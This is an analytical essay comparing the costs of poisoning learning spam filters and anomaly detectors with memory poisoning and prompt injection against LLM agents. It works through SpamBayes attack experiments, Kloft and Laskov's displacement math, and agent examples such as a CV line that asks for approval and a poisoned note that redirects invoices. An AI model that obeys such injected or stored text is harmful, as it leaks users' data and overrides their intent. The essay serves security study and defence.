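# Poisoned spam filters and poisoned agent memory: does the attacker's cost structure carry over?

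## What is being compared, and what counts as a cost to the attacker?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts what a system learns or stores by supplying some of the outside material it takes in. Evasion disguises a single input and leaves the system unchanged. A spammer who misspells a suspicious word to get one advertisement past a filter is evading it. To poison the filter, the spammer would have to change how it scores later mail.

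Since the 2000s, researchers have studied how to poison email spam filters that keep learning from incoming mail. AI agents are a newer target. An agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. Many agents now have a memory, which is text that the agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. Strangers can contribute to both systems, since anyone can send an email or publish a page that an agent may read. Researchers worked out years ago what it takes to corrupt a filter, but how much that helps with agents depends on whether the attacker faces the same costs.

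### How a spam filter learns

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the basic procedure, starting with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones (ham). Graham's program counted how often each word occurred in each set and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. When new mail arrived, the program picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from a neutral 0.5, combined their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9. Graham proposed that users label their mail with two delete buttons, one ordinary and one for spam, so that every deletion became a training example.

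SpamBayes, a popular filter that later served as the researchers' test case, uses a refinement of this score. In the account of Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the raw score of a word *w* amounts to

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of those that contain the word. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word occurs in 40 of the spam and 360 of the ham. Its score is 0.10. One more spam message with the word in it raises the score to about 0.102. A rare word moves much further: if it has occurred in two ham messages and no spam, a single spam message takes it from 0 to about 0.33. SpamBayes softens such jumps by mixing the raw score with a preset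 starting value, which counts for less as the word turns up in more messages. It then combines the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, mail scoring up to 0.15 is ham, mail above 0.9 is spam, and the filter marks everything in between "unsure".

Spam filters are open to poisoning because spam changes, so they can't train once on clean mail and stop. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* that the source and content of a concerted campaign can change hourly. Some changes are seasonal, such as the late-year surge in the word "christmas" tracked in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004). Others are deliberate attempts to evade detection. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), rewording phishing emails with a language model lowered the detection rate of every detector tested.

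*Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) measured the decay for phishing links rather than whole emails. Its best detector caught 86.3% of links when trained and tested on data from 2016. The same method, trained on the 2016 data and tested on links from 2024, caught 56.9%, while its false alarms rose from 10.8% to 19.3%. Detection had already fallen to 56.2% on links from 2019. The links for different years came from different collections, so part of the drop may reflect differences between the collections rather than the passage of time. But *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, also found decay and recommended continued retraining on fresh messages.

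Working filters are therefore online learners, meaning models that update as new examples arrive, either one at a time or by frequent retraining. Nelson and colleagues assume weekly retraining. Kumaran (2022), writing for Google in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, explained that Gmail's filters learn from what users do with their mail. A filter has to train on new mail to keep up with new spam, and spammers write much of that mail, which gives them a chance to poison the filter.

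### How an agent stores and fetches notes

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it loses that text when the session ends. Memory systems store information outside the window so that later sessions can use it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, describes a cycle that repeats with every session. Before the agent starts work, the memory system looks up stored text that seems relevant to the user's request and places it in front of that request. After the agent does the task, the system writes a record of the session into memory, often in altered form. It may extract single facts, merge the new material with old notes, or link the two.

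The open-source personal agent OpenClaw, for example, keeps its memory in ordinary text files, according to the *Memory Overview* in its documentation. One file holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and the agent loads it at the start of every direct-message session. The others are dated daily notes. The agent loads today's and yesterday's, and has a search tool for older ones.

Search of this kind usually works by top-k retrieval, which means fetching the *k* stored entries that score as most relevant to the current request. An embedding model, itself a neural network, first turns each note into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that passages with similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same with the request. The system then computes the cosine of the angle between the request's vector *q* and each note's vector *m*,

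$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

ranks the notes by the result, and hands the top *k* to the language model. With *k* set to 5 and a store of 1,000 notes, the model sees five of them, and the other 995 have no influence on that session. OpenClaw blends this similarity score with a keyword score, so that a search also finds exact strings such as error messages.

The weak point is how the model handles those five notes. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that a language model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to stop. A conventional database can keep commands and data strictly apart because its engine processes them differently, but a language model receives both as one run of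 text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV asking for approval, and the model may comply.

Memory makes the problem last longer. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so an agent can retrieve a stranger's sentence in a later session and treat it as its own knowledge. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a user preference may leak every invoice from then on.

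Memory poisoning works only if the agent stores the attacker's content, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The write rate is how often the content ends up in memory, the retrieval rate is how often a later session retrieves it, and the action rate is how often the agent then does what the attacker wanted. These rates are misleading unless the reader knows what each is a percentage of. For example, if half of all attempts end up in memory and the agent acts on 40% of those, the attack succeeds one time in five.

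### Where the attacks belong

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems by three independent distinctions, which give eight combinations. The first is whether an attack is "causative", meaning the attacker influences what the system learns by controlling some of its training data, or "exploratory", meaning the attacker only probes for mistakes the system already makes. The second is whether it attacks "integrity", by getting something bad through, or "availability", by blocking something good. The third is whether it is "targeted" at one particular item or "indiscriminate" across a broad class. The paper treats each distinction more as a spectrum than as two separate categories, especially the third.

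The two well-studied ways of poisoning a spam filter both make it block good mail. A dictionary attack sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, so the filter learns to score legitimate mail in general as suspect. A focused attack sends spam containing words the attacker expects to appear in a particular legitimate message, so the filter blocks that message.

| Attack | Influence | What goes wrong | Scope |
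|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spam (evasion) | Exploratory | Integrity | Either |
| Dictionary attack | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Prompt injection within one session | Exploratory | Mostly integrity | Either |
| Memory poisoning | Causative, in a wider sense | Mostly integrity | Either |

The label "causative" fits the last row only loosely. Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks by control over training data, and a poisoned note leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. But the attacker has changed stored information that later decisions depend on, which seems close enough to the original idea to justify the label. Most of the harms that researchers worry about, such as the redirected invoices, are failures of integrity. Availability attacks are also possible. For example, a false note could lead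 an agent to ignore a genuine supplier's emails, which would closely resemble a focused attack on a filter.

### The attacker's bill

Barreno and colleagues use "cost" differently, to describe the payoff of an attack. Their cost function assigns a number to each outcome, such as a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, and for simplicity they mostly assume that the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. They represent the attacker's own costs as limits on what the attacker knows and controls. To compare filters with agents, we need to separate those costs into access, volume, knowledge, detection and upkeep.

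Access is whatever the attacker needs to get material in front of the system. For a spam filter, it can be as little as an address to send from, though large providers keep reputation scores for senders. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who got around this by opening thousands of accounts on reputable free services and having other people, possibly paid, solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. For an agent, access means placing text in a page, document, email or tool result that the agent will process. Dash and colleagues give their attacker only this access. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory directly, or pose as the user.

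Volume is how much the attacker must supply, either as a plain count or as the attacker's share, the fraction of training examples or memory entries that come from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that gives a sense of scale for learning systems. If a learner is to make errors at a rate of at most ε, an attacker with full control over a share β of its examples can in general prevent this once

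$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error rate of 1%, the threshold is just under 1% of the examples. This is a worst case within one formal model of learning. Not every filter fits that model, and the threshold does not apply to a store from which an agent fetches individual notes.

Knowledge covers what the attacker has to find out beforehand. For a dictionary attack, the attacker needs to know little more than the language of the victim's mail, while a focused attack requires a good guess at the words of a message that has not yet arrived. Someone poisoning an agent's memory must make a similar guess if the agent finds its notes by search, because the search returns only notes that resemble what the user later asks. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the contents of the memory and works from public documentation.

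Each failed attempt that the defender can see raises the attacker's risk of detection. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection over several tries, so failed tool calls in an agent's logs may expose them early. Barreno and colleagues note that spammers who test many variants of a message must likewise avoid drawing attention by the number they send. Defenders can also make testing less informative. Taylor and colleagues explain that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find wrongly blocked mail, but would also help spammers who check whether their messages get through.

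Upkeep is whatever the attacker must keep supplying after the first success to maintain the effect, which may be nothing. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker inserts text once and never intervenes again, and the experiment tracks what happens in later sessions. A filter that retrains every week also keeps taking in genuine mail, so the attacker may have to send more spam to maintain the effect.

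The attacker has to weigh these costs against the payoff. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and explained that spam was still profitable because sending it cost practically nothing. If each response brought in $20, a million messages would earn at most $300, so spammers would lose money if sending them cost more than that. Poisoning can pay more. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that stops a rival's bid from reaching the customer, in which case one blocked email might be worth a contract. An agent with access to invoices or passwords offers prizes of similar size. The cost of an attack therefore doesn't determine on its own whether the attack is worthwhile.

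A spam filter pools many examples into one statistic for each word, while an agent retrieves a few memory entries and reads them. This difference may greatly affect some of the attacker's costs and barely affect others, so each cost has to be assessed separately. A cost carries over if someone attacking an agent also incurs it, and if it rises and falls with the same factors, such as the amount of legitimate material already in the system.

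## How was a learning spam filter poisoned, and what did it take?

In the early 2000s, spam filter developers disagreed about whether anyone could poison a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their positions tended to match what they sold. Two companies with other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked against filters that count words, while Paul Graham and a company with a word-counting filter said that it did little or nothing.

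Much of the dispute concerned spammers who padded their advertisements with innocent words, which is usually evasion. But Graham-Cumming, who worked on a word-counting filter called POPFile, also tried to get spam through by poisoning. He fed a filter one-word spam messages, each containing a different random string of letters, so that every real spam word came to appear in a smaller fraction of the spam. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

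The attack took more than 3,000 junk messages for each spam message delivered. It needed so many because the filter learned from every junk message as an example of spam, and more examples of spam usually make a filter classify more mail as spam. An attacker who wants the filter to block good mail has a much easier job.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, had already tried this on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. To each spam message they added about a hundred words, drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. The filter's precision, meaning the fraction of blocked mail that really was spam, fell from 85% to 67%, which implies that it blocked roughly 235 legitimate messages instead of 87. But they poisoned every spam message, about 17% of all the mail, and they thought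 a real attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers.

Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that 1% could be enough.

### What the attacker could control

Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker in two ways. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but could not control the headers, which record details such as the sender and the route. The filter also always trained on the attacker's messages as spam.

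Careful labelling doesn't protect against this attacker. The messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so users are right to mark them as spam, but training on those correct labels still corrupts the filter. In the study's main scenario, one filter serves a whole organisation and trains on everyone's mail, so the attacker can poison it by writing to any of the victim's colleagues instead of the victim.

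The filter learns in weekly batches. Nelson (2010) repeats and extends the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, and points out that the order of training makes no difference to SpamBayes. It only keeps counts, so it ends up in the same state whether it trains on a thousand messages together or one at a time. An attacker can therefore send all the poisoned messages in an hour or spread them over several weeks, provided the filter trains on them before the mail the attacker wants to block arrives.

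The restriction to spam labels matters more. Nelson also tested what happens if users mistake harmless-looking attack messages for legitimate mail and the filter trains on them as ham. When these messages made up 1% of the training set and shared header features with the attacker's later spam, the filter marked more than 80% of that spam as ham or "unsure", compared with about 10% before the attack. An attacker who can get messages labelled as ham can do with far fewer messages what took Graham-Cumming hundreds of thousands. Nelson considered this attack less plausible than the others because it depends on users making mistakes.

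### From word counts to a verdict

The raw score of a word, $P_S(w)$, compares the fraction of spam that contains the word with the fraction of ham that contains it. SpamBayes then smooths this score by mixing it with a neutral starting value:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the starting value and $s$ is the weight of the starting value. Nelson gives the defaults as $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, so the starting value counts as much as one message. A word that has appeared in only one training message, which was spam, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75.

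To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling several independent pieces of evidence. With $n$ words, the calculation is

$$S = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big), \qquad H = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big)$$

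$$I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}$$

where $F_{2n}(y)$ is the probability that a chi-square random variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom comes out no larger than $y$. $S$ is close to 1 when the words point towards spam, and $H$ is close to 1 when they point towards ham. SpamBayes compares the message score $I$ with its thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 to reach a verdict.

The method combines many weak clues into a confident verdict. A message whose only usable word scores 0.75 also scores 0.75 and is marked unsure. A message with only ten such words scores 0.94 and goes to the spam folder, even if the filter has seen each word only once before. When the evidence on both sides is equally strong, $S$ and $H$ cancel out and the message scores 0.5. A partly successful attack therefore tends to leave legitimate mail marked unsure rather than spam.

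### Why rare words do the damage

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker then adds 100 spam messages containing two particular words, one common in the victim's legitimate mail and the other rare. The table gives both words' raw scores, without smoothing.

| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it | Score before | Score after 100 attack messages | Attack messages needed to pass 0.9 |
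|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 | about 44,500 |
| Rare | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 45 |

After the attack, each word appears in roughly 2% to 3% of the spam. The common word still counts as evidence of legitimate mail because it appears in 10% of ham. But the rare word appears in only 0.1% of ham, so it is now about twenty times as frequent in spam and counts as evidence of spam.

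Smoothing hardly helps. Before the attack, it raises the rare word's score from 0.17 to 0.21. The attacker's messages then bring the number of messages containing the word to 106, so the starting value has almost no weight and the smoothed score is still 0.95.

Even without an attacker, a SpamBayes filter had once rated a legitimate work email as certain spam. Peters (2003) described the case to the SpamBayes developers' list in *A spectacular false positive*. The email, from a colleague, was a statistical report with almost no English and about 100 kilobytes of whole numbers. Around 140 of those numbers counted as evidence of spam, mostly because each had appeared once in a single spam message. About half a dozen strong clues showed that the email came from his colleague, but they were far too few to outweigh the numbers. Peters mainly blamed his habit of training the filter only on its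 mistakes, which had left many words that appeared only once in its training data.

His experience also suggests that the attacker loses little by not controlling the headers. A familiar sender produces a handful of good clues, and enough bad ones can outweigh them.

The attacker can also exploit timing. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described how someone could train a user's filter to treat a word as a sign of spam by repeatedly sending the user spam containing it. This would work poorly for a word already common in the user's legitimate mail, but better for one about to become common. The post's example was "Fahrenheit" shortly before the release of Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11*.

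### The dictionary attack

In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message doesn't change any other word's score, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word. They simulated this ideal attack and then tested versions that an attacker could actually send.

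The mail came from a research collection of 92,189 messages built around emails made public in the Enron trial. The researchers drew a mailbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and split it into ten equal parts. They trained the filter on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The attack words came from either an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

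With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the enlarged mailbox, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. In Nelson's rerun, the figure was 37%, compared with 18% for the spelling dictionary and 96% for the ideal attack. A list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words reached 19%, slightly more than the dictionary, which was four times as long. Usenet postings contain the slang and misspellings that people use in email and that a dictionary leaves out. Only about 16,100 of the dictionary's words occurred anywhere in the mail collection, so more than 80% of the words in the dictionary attack had no effect.

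These percentages include ham that the filter marked unsure. Barreno and colleagues report ham marked spam and ham marked unsure separately for a smaller mailbox of about 1,000 messages, again with the attacker supplying 1%. The Usenet attack sent 24% of ham to the spam folder and caused another 29% to be marked unsure. Users could still find the ham in the unsure folder, but they would have to search through a lot of spam. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat marking ham unsure as nearly as bad as marking it spam. They expect users in this position to stop using the filter, which would let the spammer's advertisements reach the inbox.

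The attacker's share was 1% in both sets of experiments, whether that meant 101 messages or about ten. Share is the natural measure because the formula for the raw score contains only fractions, so the score stays the same if the amounts of legitimate mail, ordinary spam and attack mail all double. Nelson compared mailboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages and found that size made little difference at a given share, although the smaller mailbox in Barreno and colleagues' experiment did suffer more, with 53% of ham misclassified. Still, the number of messages the attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the mail already in the system.

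### What 1% leaves out

The attacker's share of the training data is much larger when measured in tokens, the units that SpamBayes counts, most of which are words. An average clean message contained somewhat under 300 tokens, while a Usenet attack message contained 90,000. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 204 attack messages, or 2% of the mailbox, the Usenet attack held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail together, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. By the same arithmetic, the attacker with "1% control" supplied about three quarters of the tokens that the filter trained on.

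Nelson and colleagues reply that the number of messages is more visible than their size. That may be true for someone looking at an inbox, but a mail server can easily check the size of each message. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, and fewer than 0.01% had more than 25,000. The collection had lost many of its attachments, so real mail probably contains more large messages. Nelson objects that an attacker could divide the word list among many smaller messages. This would keep most of the effect, but at 5,000 words per message, the 90,000-word list would need eighteen messages instead of one, and the attack would grow from 101 messages to about 1,800, or 15% of the mailbox.

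Sending such large messages also costs money. If a word and the space after it take about eight characters, each Usenet attack message is around 700 kilobytes and the whole attack is around 70 megabytes. That is a trivial amount to send to one organisation with a shared filter. But if a million people each train their own filter on 10,000 messages, poisoning them all takes about 100 million messages and 70 terabytes of data. The spammers Graham described made a profit because sending a message cost practically nothing, which would be less true of messages hundreds of times the normal size.

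### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about the target can avoid most of this effort, because a focused attack needs only the likely words of one expected email. For a rival's bid, those might be the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. Companies often write bids from a template, which makes the words easier to guess.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on a mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. They simulated the attacker's knowledge by giving each word in the target a fixed chance of appearing in the attack. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. With 300 messages and only 30% of the words, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

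Nelson's later version of the experiment found a stronger effect. With 101 attack messages in a mailbox of 10,000 and an attacker who knew half of the target's words, the filter misclassified the target more than 90% of the time. Nelson had changed the setup so that the attacker knew an exact fraction of each target's words, which reduced the role of luck, and every target had more than 100 tokens. The change in length probably explains more of the difference, because a longer email has more rare words for the attacker to poison. If so, the later figures are a better guide for something like a contract bid, and the earlier ones for everyday mail of mixed length.

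Barreno and colleagues show how much each additional piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They ran 35 focused attacks on mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, in which the attacker supplied 1% of the messages, or about ten.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target still marked ham | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
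| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses 30% of the email's words can usually get it reclassified from ham to unsure, but almost never to spam. If the victim keeps unsure mail in the inbox, the attack achieves nothing, and the attacker would need to guess most of the words to send the bid to the spam folder.

Wrong guesses do very little harm to the attack, because an extra word in an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of the others. Missed words aren't a serious problem either. Each attack message lowers the score of any word it doesn't contain, since that word now appears in a smaller fraction of the spam, but only slightly. In the earlier example, 100 attack messages without the rare word would have lowered its score only from 0.167 to 0.164, while including the word raised its score to 0.95.

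The focused attack messages in Nelson's experiments were about as long as ordinary emails, so an attacker who sent 1% of the messages also sent roughly 1% of the words. The dictionary attacker sent about 300 times as much text per message and had a weaker effect on any particular email. In this system, an attacker who knows even a little about the target email can therefore do more damage with far less text. That knowledge also makes the attack harder to detect. Nelson and colleagues tested two defences in the same paper, and the one that caught every dictionary message could not distinguish focused messages from ordinary spam.

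### How people who worked on filters reacted

Other filters were also at risk. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later retelling of the experiments, BogoFilter and the spam filter in the Thunderbird email program use the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes, as does the learning component of SpamAssassin. They differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens. SpamAssassin also applies hand-written rules that don't change with training, so poisoning the learned part would do less harm there.

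Justin Mason of the SpamAssassin project, who had worked with Stern on the 2004 attack, brought the 2008 paper to the SpamBayes mailing list. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, wrote that the new attack was very similar to the 2004 one and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He also asked how big the messages had to be if so few of them could do so much damage, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. He thought the paper's defence against dictionary attacks might be worth adding anyway. A week later, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he probably did something similar by intuition whenever he trained his filter by hand.

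Mason was right to ask about size, given the 90,000-word messages. His remark about spammers is weaker evidence because it covers only what one developer had noticed, and he would have been more likely to notice a mass campaign than a few dozen emails aimed at one company.

Stern and colleagues had suggested why mass campaigns might not happen. They compared the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each does better by leaving the work to others. A spammer who refuses to add the poison words sends cleaner advertisements that are more likely to get through, and weakens the attack for everyone else. Nelson and colleagues' attack removes the need for cooperation, since one sender can supply the 1%. But the incentive problem remains, because a user who switches off a broken filter receives every spammer's mail, including mail from competitors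 who did not contribute. By contrast, a company that poisons a filter to block a rival's bid keeps the whole benefit, and it may need only about a hundred emails of ordinary length.

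## How does the attacker's bill grow when the learner never stops updating?

The SpamBayes experiments trained a filter once on a poisoned mailbox and then tested it. A filter in use keeps retraining, so new mail dilutes the attacker's messages, and old messages may eventually drop out of the training set. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives the clearest mathematical account of how retraining affects the attacker's costs, though for a simpler system, a detector that flags unusual requests to a web server. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular hostile request. This is an integrity attack, like most memory poisoning but unlike the dictionary and focused attacks.

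### A detector that follows its traffic

The detector turns each request into a point in a space with many dimensions, for instance by counting the short sequences of bytes in it. It stores a centre *c*, which is the average of the points it has trained on, and a radius *r*. It accepts any point within *r* of the centre and rejects the rest. It trains only on points it accepts, and each one pulls the centre slightly towards itself. The radius stays fixed, since operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. Kloft and Laskov add that a self-adjusting radius would give attackers something else to poison.

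Sending the hostile request over and over achieves nothing, because the detector rejects it every time and never trains on it. The attacker has to send points that the detector accepts and that lie towards the hostile one, dragging the centre along until the hostile request falls inside the radius. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

where $c_0$ is the centre before the attack, $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ points, and $a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from $c_0$ towards the hostile request. A displacement of 1 means that the centre has moved one full radius in the attacker's direction. If the hostile request lies 0.2 radii outside the boundary, the attacker needs a displacement of 0.2.

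The best place for an attack point is on the boundary, directly in line with the target. Any point the detector accepts equals the centre plus an offset no longer than *r*, and only the part of the offset along $a$ adds to the displacement. That part is largest when the offset is $r\,a$. The boundary then moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out.

### A detector that keeps everything

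Suppose the detector starts with *n* clean points, never discards anything, and receives only attack points from then on. The first attack point is one of $n+1$ points in the average, so it moves the centre by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius. The next moves it by $1/(n+2)$, and so on:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Solving for the number of points gives

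$$i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

The number of attack points needed therefore grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. With 1,000 clean points, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points, and moving it by three takes at least 19,086. Each further radius multiplies the total number of points, clean and attack combined, by about 2.7, because the attacker's earlier points, like the clean ones, make the centre harder to move. Nelson and Anthony Joseph showed this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof.

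### What forgetting costs

Keeping every past point slows the attacker, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt. If the detector has averaged 100,000 points and the legitimate traffic then changes permanently, the centre needs another 100,000 points to move halfway to the new average. Web traffic varies even with the time of day, so Kloft and Laskov consider such a detector to be of little practical use.

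A detector that forgets gives every new point the same weight, however long it has been running. Kloft and Laskov prove their result for a rule in which each new point *x* replaces one copy of the current average:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x - c_i)$$

An attack point on the boundary now moves the centre by exactly $1/n$ of a radius each time, so

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With *n* = 1,000, one radius costs 1,000 points and three radii cost 3,000. The attacker's cost has gone from exponential to linear.

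Other ways of forgetting don't help the defender. If the detector discards a random old point, the result is the same on average. Discarding the oldest point is somewhat worse for the defender, though Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar. The clean points, which slow the centre's movement, are discarded first. By the same kind of calculation, the attacker then needs roughly 700 points to move the centre by the first radius.

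Kloft and Laskov simulated a learner that preserves variety by discarding the old point most similar to each new one. With 100 starting points and 500 attack points, the centre moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the rule did about as well as keeping everything, but in 100 dimensions it did worse than replacing the average.

The remaining compromise is a larger *n*. Doubling it doubles both the attacker's effort and the time the detector needs to catch up with a genuine change.

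A detector that forgets takes fewer attack points to poison, but the poison wears off, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep adding them. Once the attack stops, each legitimate point that the detector accepts removes on average $1/n$ of the remaining displacement. With *n* = 1,000, half of it is gone after about 700 legitimate points. In a detector that has kept 100,000 points, moving the centre by only 0.1 radii takes at least 10,517 attack points, but halving that displacement then takes about 110,000 legitimate ones.

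### When legitimate data keep arriving

Both calculations assume that the attacker supplies every new point. In practice, legitimate requests arrive as well and pull the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the incoming points. An attack point, which arrives with probability $\nu$, moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. A legitimate point, which arrives with probability $1-\nu$, moves it back by an average of $D/n$. The expected displacement therefore follows

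$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)}{n}$$

where *i* now counts all incoming points. The pull backwards grows with the displacement, and progress stops when the two effects balance:

$$E(D_i) = \left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\Big)^{i}\right)\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} \;\le\; \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the incoming points can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With *n* = 1,000, the centre covers 94% of that distance within the first 3,000 points, about 150 of which come from the attacker. Further attack points at the same share only keep the centre there.

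The table compares the three results for *n* = 1,000. In the two middle columns, the attacker supplies every new point.

| Displacement wanted | Minimum attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points if it forgets | Minimum share if legitimate data keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 105 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

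An attacker with full control has to supply a certain number of points once. If the attacker's share is limited, the attacker competes with legitimate traffic and has to keep sending at least *D* points for every legitimate one until the hostile request gets through.

The cap applies to the centre's average displacement, so the centre can move further by chance. For *n* = 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii once the centre has settled. An attacker who needs 0.06 radii might reach that distance by waiting for a favourable run of legitimate traffic. A larger window reduces these swings. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points, the centre followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 steps.

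The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point, which becomes less realistic as the centre moves. Once the detector starts rejecting legitimate requests, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by monitoring false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of legitimate requests, it returns to a safe earlier state. The cap then becomes

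$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If the attacker has a 5% share and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The false-alarm limit keeps the attacker from getting around the limit on the attacker's share, but it doesn't replace that limit.

### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to a German research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal traffic. They took 20 known attacks on web software from a standard security-testing toolkit as the hostile requests.

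They first gave the attacker full control. The detector started with 250 points, had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and discarded the old point most similar to each new one. All 20 attacks succeeded after the attacker replaced between 2% and 35% of the starting points, which took roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula $i/n$ predicts, partly because the attacker had to build each point out of real byte sequences.

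The attacks needed few points because the hostile requests were so close to normal ones. In a second test with 1,000 training points, they lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At such distances the exponential result gives almost no protection. Reaching the furthest request would take at least 196 points against a detector that keeps all its data, compared with 179 against one that discards some. The difference is dramatic at three radii, but a displacement that large is unrealistic. Beyond two radii, the accepted region no longer overlaps the original one, so the detector would reject all normal traffic and somebody would notice.

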